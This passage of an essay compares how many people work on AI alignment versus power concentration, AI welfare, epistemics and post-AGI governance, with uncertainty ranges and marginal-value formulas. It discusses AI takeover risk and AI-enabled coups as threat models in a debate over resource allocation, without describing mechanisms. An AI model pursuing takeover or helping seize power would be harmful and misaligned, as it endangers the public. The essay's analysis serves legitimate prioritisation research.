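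The widest range for the ratio runs from 11 to 100. The low end divides the lowest alignment count by the highest count for power concentration, and the high end divides the highest alignment count by the lowest count for power concentration. Each end assumes that every judgement on one side was too strict and every judgement on the other was too generous.

The narrowest range for the ratio pairs the low estimate with the low and the high with the high, which gives 22 to 50. This range is right if the uncertainty comes only from the counting rules, such as what share of a part-timer's week to include or whether to count support staff, and the counter applies the same rules to both groups. It doesn't account for missing information, such as not knowing how many people EuroSafeAI has.

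The third way treats the errors on the two sides as independent. The middle of each range is its geometric mean, 460 FTE for alignment and 14 for power concentration, so the middle ratio is about 33 to 1. The ends of the alignment range are a factor of 1.41 from its middle, and the ends of the other range are a factor of 2.13 from its middle. Ratios multiply, so the errors combine through their logarithms:

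√((ln 1.41)² + (ln 2.13)²) = √(0.12 + 0.57) ≈ 0.83

A natural logarithm of 0.83 is a factor of 2.3, which puts the ratio between about 14 and 76. This is probably the most sensible of the three ranges, because the uncertainty comes partly from the counting rules and partly from what we don't know.

These ranges don't cover every error. If Todd is right that 1,000 or 2,000 people work on loss of control, the middle ratio rises to between 72 and 144. Accounting for the people missing from Hadshar's circle and the auditors who serve both problems would lower it by an unknown amount. The result could fairly be written as "about 30 to 1, plausibly 14 to 76, in FTE, counting only specialists, for December 2026".

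### The other areas

The same method gives the ratios for the other areas. Every row uses the alignment range for December 2026. With the unadjusted range for September 2025, every ratio would be about a fifth lower.

| Area | FTE | Widest range | Same strictness on both sides | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power concentration | 6.5 to 29.5 | 11 to 100 | 22 to 50 | 33 |
| AI welfare | 13.5 to 53 | 6 to 48 | 12 to 24 | 17 |
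| AI epistemics | 16 to 83 | 4 to 41 | 8 to 20 | 13 |
| Post-AGI governance | 6.4 to 30.7 | 11 to 102 | 21 to 51 | 33 |
| Longtermist space governance alone | 2 to 8 | 41 to 325 | 81 to 163 | 115 |
| All four areas together | 42.4 to 196.2 | 1.7 to 15 | 3 to 8 | 5 |

The individual digits in the "middle" column are unreliable. For power concentration, both 14 and 76 fit the evidence, so even the first digit of 33 is a guess. The ratio is still in the tens, and a claim that it is 3 to 1 or 300 to 1 almost certainly comes from mixing scopes or units. The same is true of post-AGI governance.

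For AI welfare and AI epistemics, even the number of digits is uncertain, since each range starts in single figures. The counts support little more precise than "around 15 to 1, and possibly a third of that". For all four areas together, the ratio is probably in single figures, well below the popular picture of hundreds to one.

The ratios in the table are also too uncertain to rank the areas. The widest ranges for power concentration and AI welfare overlap from 11 to 48, although their ratios of 33 and 17 make power concentration look twice as neglected. Only longtermist space governance clearly differs from AI welfare and AI epistemics, and it has so few people that one resignation could change its ratio by a quarter or more.

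Most of the uncertainty in the ratio comes from the smaller count. In the calculation for power concentration, that count contributes 0.57 of the 0.69 under the square root, more than 80%. Adding twenty full-time people to power concentration would lower the middle ratio from 33 to about 14, while adding them to alignment would raise it only to about 35. Someone with a day to improve the ratio would therefore do better to ask the eight or so organisations in the power concentration table how many people work on the problem, and for how many days a week, than to recheck McAleese's list.

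## What a ratio says about where the next person or dollar should go

People who quote a ratio of 20 or 30 to 1 usually want to show that the next person or dollar should go to the smaller field. That conclusion depends on how the gains from extra work change as a field grows. The usual assumption is logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of a field's resources brings the same gain. Adding 30 people to a field of 30 then helps as much as adding 600 to a field of 600.

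### The value of one more person

The calculation needs three quantities for each problem. Scale, S, is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability, T, is the share of the problem that people would solve by doubling the number who work on it. The last is n, the number who work on it now. One extra person amounts to about 1.44/n of a doubling, where 1.44 is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of 2, so

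value of the next person ≈ 1.44 × S × T ÷ n

Suppose 600 people work on alignment and 30 on power concentration, and doubling either field would solve 1% of its problem. The next person on alignment would then solve 1.44 × 1% ÷ 600 = 0.0024% of that problem, and the next person on power concentration would solve 0.048% of theirs. If the two problems are equally large, the person on power concentration does 20 times as much good.

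The 1.44 is the same for every problem, so a comparison needs only S × T ÷ n, where S × T is the problem's weight. If alignment has 20 times as many people as a smaller field, the next person does more good in the smaller field unless its weight is less than one twentieth of alignment's. At the middle estimate of 33 to 1, the threshold is one thirty-third, and across the plausible range of 14 to 76 it runs from one fourteenth to one seventy-sixth. The same formula works for donors, with yearly spending in place of n.

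### When 95 to 5 is the right split

A volunteer only needs to know where one more person would do the most good. A large funder, who can influence where many people go, also needs to know the best split. As long as the next person would do more good in one field than in the other, moving somebody there raises the total. The total is highest when the next person would do equal good in both, which happens when

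number on alignment ÷ number on power concentration = weight of alignment ÷ weight of power concentration

So the best split is proportional to the weights. For somebody who gives the two problems weights of 95 and 5, the best split is 95 to 5, and 600 to 30 is almost that. The table gives results for other weights, with the total fixed at 630 people.

| Weight of power concentration, if alignment has 100 | Value of its next person, compared with alignment's | Best number on power concentration |
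|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 times | 315 |
| 20 | 4 times | 105 |
| 10 | 2 times | 57 |
| 5 | equal | 30 |
| 2 | 0.4 times | 12 |

A lopsided ratio is therefore evidence of neglect only when combined with a view about how much weight each problem deserves. Calling power concentration neglected at 20 to 1 implies that it deserves more than a twentieth of alignment's weight. Many people would accept that modest claim, but a head count can't establish it.

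The same reasoning gives the weights at which the present split across all five areas would be right. The second column below shows the midpoint of each FTE range for December 2026. The fourth column shows invented weights for somebody who cares most about alignment but takes the other areas seriously.

| Area | FTE now | Weight that would justify this | Invented weight | Best FTE at the invented weight | Value of the next person, compared with alignment's |
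|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 460 | 83 | 60 | 331 | 1 |
| Power concentration | 14 | 3 | 15 | 83 | 8 |
| AI welfare | 27 | 5 | 5 | 28 | 1.4 |
| AI epistemics | 36 | 7 | 10 | 55 | 2 |
| Post-AGI governance | 14 | 3 | 10 | 55 | 5 |

On these weights, AI welfare has almost exactly the right number of people, even though alignment has 17 times as many. The next person would be slightly more useful in AI welfare than in alignment, but only because alignment has more than its share. Power concentration and post-AGI governance have the same number of people relative to alignment, but the next person would be more useful in power concentration because it has a higher weight.

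### Todd's use of the assumption, and his caution

In the 80,000 Hours career guide, Todd applies logarithmic returns to a larger gap. He writes that if AI risk and global health were of similar scale and AI risk received 1% as many resources, extra work on AI would be about 100 times as effective on average. He adjusts this figure up because a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe is equivalent to about 800 million deaths, even without counting future generations, and down because AI risk is harder to make progress on than global health. His final estimate, which he describes as an attempt to balance these factors, is still about 100.

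Todd also guesses that 10,000 determined people could together lower the risks from AI by 1%, which he values at 80 million lives or more, about 8,000 per person. This is an average, and under logarithmic returns the next person can save far more or far fewer. If the 1% is the gain from growing the field from 1,000 people to 10,000, the first person added would save about 35,000 lives and the last about 3,500.

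He warns against taking such products at face value. If scale, neglectedness and solvability could each vary by a factor of 100, problems could differ by a factor of a million. In practice, he says, the factors tend to offset each other, because the biggest and most neglected problems are often less solvable. He also mentions regression to the mean (an extreme estimate is probably extreme partly by mistake), modesty about one's own judgement, and spillovers from work on one problem to others. He still thinks the differences are large.

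AI welfare is an example of the offset. Birnbaum went to a conference on it half expecting it to be a top priority, and left thinking that the stakes could be enormous but that the outcome is harder to influence than he had supposed. Researchers have no reliable indicators of consciousness in AI systems, and they know little about what would be good or bad for a conscious system. This makes it hard to choose an intervention, and may partly explain why so few people work in the field.

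To put Todd's caution into numbers, someone who thinks that half of an apparent advantage, measured in logarithms, is error or offset should replace the advantage with its square root. An advantage of 20 then becomes about 4.5, and one of 100 becomes 10.

The guide's ranking also suggests that Todd doesn't apply the formula mechanically. It puts loss of control, power concentration and engineered pandemics in a near tie at the top, although by its own figures far more people work on loss of control than on power concentration. The formula would produce a tie only if loss of control had tens of times the weight of power concentration, which the guide doesn't claim. The ranking more likely reflects Todd's doubts about large multipliers.

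### Fields that are too small to be efficient

Logarithmic returns imply that the first few people in a field each achieve the most. This may be wrong for a very new field, where researchers have few colleagues to check their work and few funders who understand their proposals. Those difficulties would fit the Coefficient Giving employee's prediction of "rough going" for the first 50 people working on power concentration.

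Suppose that returns rise until a field has about 50 people and become logarithmic after that. One formula with this shape is

value of the next person = weight × n ÷ (n² + 50²)

For a field of 600, this gives almost the same result as before. For a field of 30, it gives about a quarter of the earlier value, so the advantage over alignment at equal weights falls from 20 to about 5. For a field of ten, the advantage is 2.3. Rising returns also make people more useful if they join together. In a field of ten, 20 people who joined at once would each add about 1.7 times as much as someone who joined alone, so a funder who can recruit a group has a better case than a lone volunteer.

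The main reply is that early work also produces information, which a formula that counts only direct progress leaves out. If five people try an idea, others learn whether to copy it or avoid it. Hardly anybody has tested any approach to power concentration, so the first serious attempts could change what people believe about how tractable the problem is.

### Help from people outside the field

The n in the formula may also be too low, because lawyers, officials and campaigners who work against concentrated power in general may already be reducing the extreme risk. In the earlier illustration, 10,000 of them contributed a combined 10 to 100 FTE. Adding that to the 30 specialists raises n to between 40 and 130, and the advantage at equal weights falls from 20 to between 4.6 and 15.

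Alignment also gets outside help. If all 500 people in post-training count fully as alignment workers, the total rises from 600 to 1,100, and the advantage goes back up to between 8 and 28.

The alternative is to keep n as the number of specialists and lower the tractability. If antitrust lawyers and election monitors are already making most of the progress, doubling the 30 specialists will change less than it otherwise would. Either adjustment is reasonable, but making both would count the lawyers' and monitors' work twice.

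### Work that later AI could do

Some work loses most of its value if much better AI arrives soon. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of drug discovery. If AI will soon find candidate drugs much faster than people can, searching by hand only helps until then. They think the same about preparing for nanotechnology and for technology that reshapes human preferences, which will probably come late. They would still like a few people to develop expertise in them.

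MacAskill and Moorhouse see much less room for waiting in the four areas compared here. AI could damage the public's ability to reason before it is good enough to help govern such effects. People who want power could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or a company, and they would then control the superintelligence that came later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this risk to arise before the risk of AI takeover, because seizing power is easier when AI systems are helping people who already have some.

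Other problems will arise late, but the chance to deal with them comes early. The United States and China could agree now to share power and resources whoever wins the race to superintelligence, since each would prefer a guaranteed 20% to a 20% chance of everything. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Acting early also matters because a treaty takes years to negotiate and a politician elected today may still be in office when superintelligence arrives.

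Early work can also make later AI useful sooner. Collecting good data on past policy decisions, or getting a ministry's procurement rules changed so that its staff can use advanced AI, might bring AI's help forward by a few months. MacAskill and Moorhouse think even a few months could matter greatly when events are moving fast.

The case for working on AI welfare now depends on the kind of work. Birnbaum thinks future AI systems would probably rediscover any deep theoretical insights people find now, and with better tools. Work on norms is different because norms can become entrenched. He cites the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's suggestion that factory farming may persist largely because it took hold before people had seriously thought about it, and that they would probably reject it if somebody proposed it today.

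The formula discounts work that can be postponed. If later AI would redo 90% of a theoretical project on consciousness in time for it to matter, the project has a tenth of its apparent value, and an advantage of 17 to 1 shrinks to 1.7 to 1. But the same discount applies to alignment research, some of which AI agents can already do. Birnbaum argues, however, that people who think existential risk is highest now and will decline later have a special reason to work on AI safety first.

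### Few openings, and the danger of doing harm

A low head count may mean that people have overlooked a problem or that there are few jobs working on it. 80,000 Hours writes that there "certainly aren't many jobs" working directly on power concentration, and that it knows of no interventions it would confidently direct lots of people to. If one in ten people who want to work on power concentration can find or create a paid job, compared with one in two for alignment, power concentration's advantage at equal weights falls from 20 to 4.

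This objection weakens the case for the next person more than the case for the next dollar. Where suitable applicants outnumber posts, a donor can create a post, which another applicant can't do. Two of the small fields showed signs of this. The foundation that funds doctoral students in cooperative AI had 240 applicants for its 14 places in 2026, and the 2025 call on digital sentience left about $2.5 million of vetted projects without funding. Money helps much less where a field lacks people who can start projects. Someone who can found an organisation is then worth more than an ordinary applicant or a donation, but the formula doesn't reflect this because it treats all people as alike.

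People also differ in what they are good at. The career guide recommends an excellent opportunity on a second-tier problem over a mediocre one on a top problem. A machine-learning engineer who would be five times as useful in alignment as in drafting rules for AI procurement should divide the 20 by five before comparing the two fields.

The formula can never give a negative result, but real work can do harm. 80,000 Hours fears that publicising how a small group could seize power would give ideas to people who want it and provoke opposition from those who stand to gain. It might start a scramble in which people seize power because they expect others to. Preventing power concentration could also worsen other risks, since a single dominant AI developer would feel less pressure to neglect safety, and a single dominant country would have no rival great power to fight. 80,000 Hours says it is unclear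 whether power concentration would make the other AI risks better or worse overall.

For these reasons it advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now, although working directly on the risk is probably the best option for anyone well placed to do so. It suggests using less adversarial language and favoring work that is hard to misuse, such as transparency rules and alignment audits, over detailed accounts of how a takeover could happen.

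How much this matters depends on the size of the harm. If one newcomer in four does as much harm as each of the other three does good, the average good per newcomer is halved (0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5), and an advantage of 20 becomes 10. If the harmful newcomer does three times as much harm, the average falls to zero and the advantage disappears, however large it was. One widely read description of how to stage a coup could plausibly do that much harm, and nobody could withdraw it.

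Audits serve both fields, which also removes some of the need to choose between them. With 600 people in one field and 30 in the other, and the larger field weighted 20 times as heavily, the next specialist is worth the same in either. An auditor whose work counted fully towards both would be worth twice as much as a specialist.

### The dispute over takeover risk

How much the other problems matter also depends on whether humans are still in charge when they arise. In March 2025, commenting on the forum post that announced MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, Greg Colbourn argued that AI takeover overrides every other challenge because it is the default outcome of building superintelligence. He put the probability of takeover at about 90%.

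Moorhouse answered that a risk doesn't deserve all the resources just because it would ruin everything else. A car crash on the way to a wedding would undo all the preparations, but no couple spends the whole budget on car safety. Colbourn thought a better comparison was a mission to Mars that half the invited engineers expected to be fatal. They agreed on the principle but disagreed about how likely the disaster is and whether anyone can prevent it.

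Moorhouse then compared someone who puts the chance of takeover at 60% with someone who puts it at 1%. If the two kinds of work are equally tractable and neglected, the first person thinks work on takeover is 60 times as important as the second person does. But other work matters only if there is no takeover, so the first person still thinks it is 40/99, or about 0.4, times as important as the second person does. Moorhouse concluded that the disagreement might be less sharp than it seems.

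That is true of the value of other work taken alone, on which the two people differ by a factor of only 2.5. For somebody choosing between the two kinds of work, the differences multiply, so the two people's comparisons are about 150 times apart.

Head counts can now go back in. Hold them fixed at 600 and 30, let p be the chance of takeover, and assume equal tractability. The next person in the smaller field is then worth

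(1 − p) ÷ 30, against p ÷ 600 for alignment, a ratio of 20 × (1 − p) ÷ p

This assumes that the other problem is as bad as a takeover and is certain to occur if there is no takeover. In the last column of the table, that chance is 10% instead.

| Chance of AI takeover | Value of the next person on the other problem, compared with alignment, if it is certain | The same, if its chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|
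| 1% | 1,980 times | 198 times |
| 10% | 180 times | 18 times |
| 60% | 13 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 2.2 times | 0.2 times |

So somebody who puts the chance of takeover at 60% sees far less value in the smaller field than somebody who puts it at 1%, but may still prefer it. With the more cautious 10%, the two kinds of work are equally valuable when the chance of takeover is two thirds, so somebody at 60% and somebody at 90% would make opposite choices from the same head counts.

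The table may discount AI-enabled coups too heavily by multiplying their importance by 1 − p, since a coup could happen before any AI takeover. Another complication is that people with very high estimates of p often think alignment research won't work. Colbourn believes the only way to avoid takeover is to stop building superintelligence. On that view, work on other AI problems is redundant, but the tractability of alignment is also close to zero, so the next person should campaign for a global moratorium instead of joining either field.

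### The proposal to give AI welfare 5%

In July 2024 the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, held a week-long debate on whether AI welfare should be a priority. *Announcing AI Welfare Debate Week (July 1-7)* defined a priority as 5% of the movement's unrestricted talent and 5% of its unrestricted funding, meaning people and money free to go to any cause. If returns are logarithmic, calling AI welfare a priority by this definition means giving it a twentieth of the combined weight of everything the movement works on, including global health and farmed animals.

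A user called JWS converted the percentages into people and dollars in *Making AI welfare an EA priority requires justifications*. Some 8,983 people had taken Giving What We Can's lifetime pledge to give part of their income to charity, and 5% of them is about 449. The movement's funding for 2023 was an estimated $980.8 million, and 5% of that is $49 million. JWS assumed that both would have to come from other causes, and noted that animal welfare as a whole received about $54 million. JWS was happy for the movement to fund a few researchers, such as Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, but thought nobody had justified a change of this size. Most of the posts argued only that AI welfare might be enormously important, which JWS considered too weak a reason to take resources from work that was already helping.

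A commenter who had helped to survey the movement objected to the denominator because many pledgers are retired, or work in ordinary jobs in order to donate, and can't take up research on AI welfare. In the survey, 8.7% of respondents worked at an effective altruist organisation, which implied about 1,300 people, 5% of whom would be about 67. Including people who do direct work elsewhere raises this to about 114, but the commenter thought even that was too high, since many of these people work in operations.

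Whether the proposal was radical depends on the denominator. The December 2026 count includes 14 to 53 FTE on AI welfare. The 449 would be 8 to 32 times that number, and the 67 would be 1.3 to 5 times.

The money has a similar problem. A commenter under the announcement pointed out that the definition gave no timescale. If it meant the next year or so, the commenter wrote, the movement would have to find ways to spend about $10 million on AI welfare by the end of 2025, which might be impractical even if the work was valuable. Another, who agreed that AI welfare is important, replied to JWS that the field had neither the trained people nor the strategy to absorb $50 million a year, and that giving it so much over the next few years "could easily make things worse". A gradual version of the proposal would have spent $5–10 million in the first year and employed about 45 people by the middle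 of the second, growing only as good opportunities appeared. The field now has about that many people, although many are university philosophers who may have no connection with the movement.

The main dispute about substance was again whether to postpone the work. One commenter wanted the movement to leave AI welfare to aligned superintelligent advisers and spend its resources on reaching that point safely. Someone replied that by then AI systems may be so much a part of social life that their treatment would be very hard to change. They also doubted that such advisers would help choose the right moral assumptions, however well they reasoned from them.

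According to *AI Welfare Debate Week retrospective*, 558 people marked their view on a sliding scale, and 53 of them moved their mark by at least a quarter of the scale during the week. The final votes were spread across the scale, but they are hard to interpret. One reader complained that somebody who wanted to give AI welfare 3% would have to mark strong disagreement, next to people who wanted to give it nothing.
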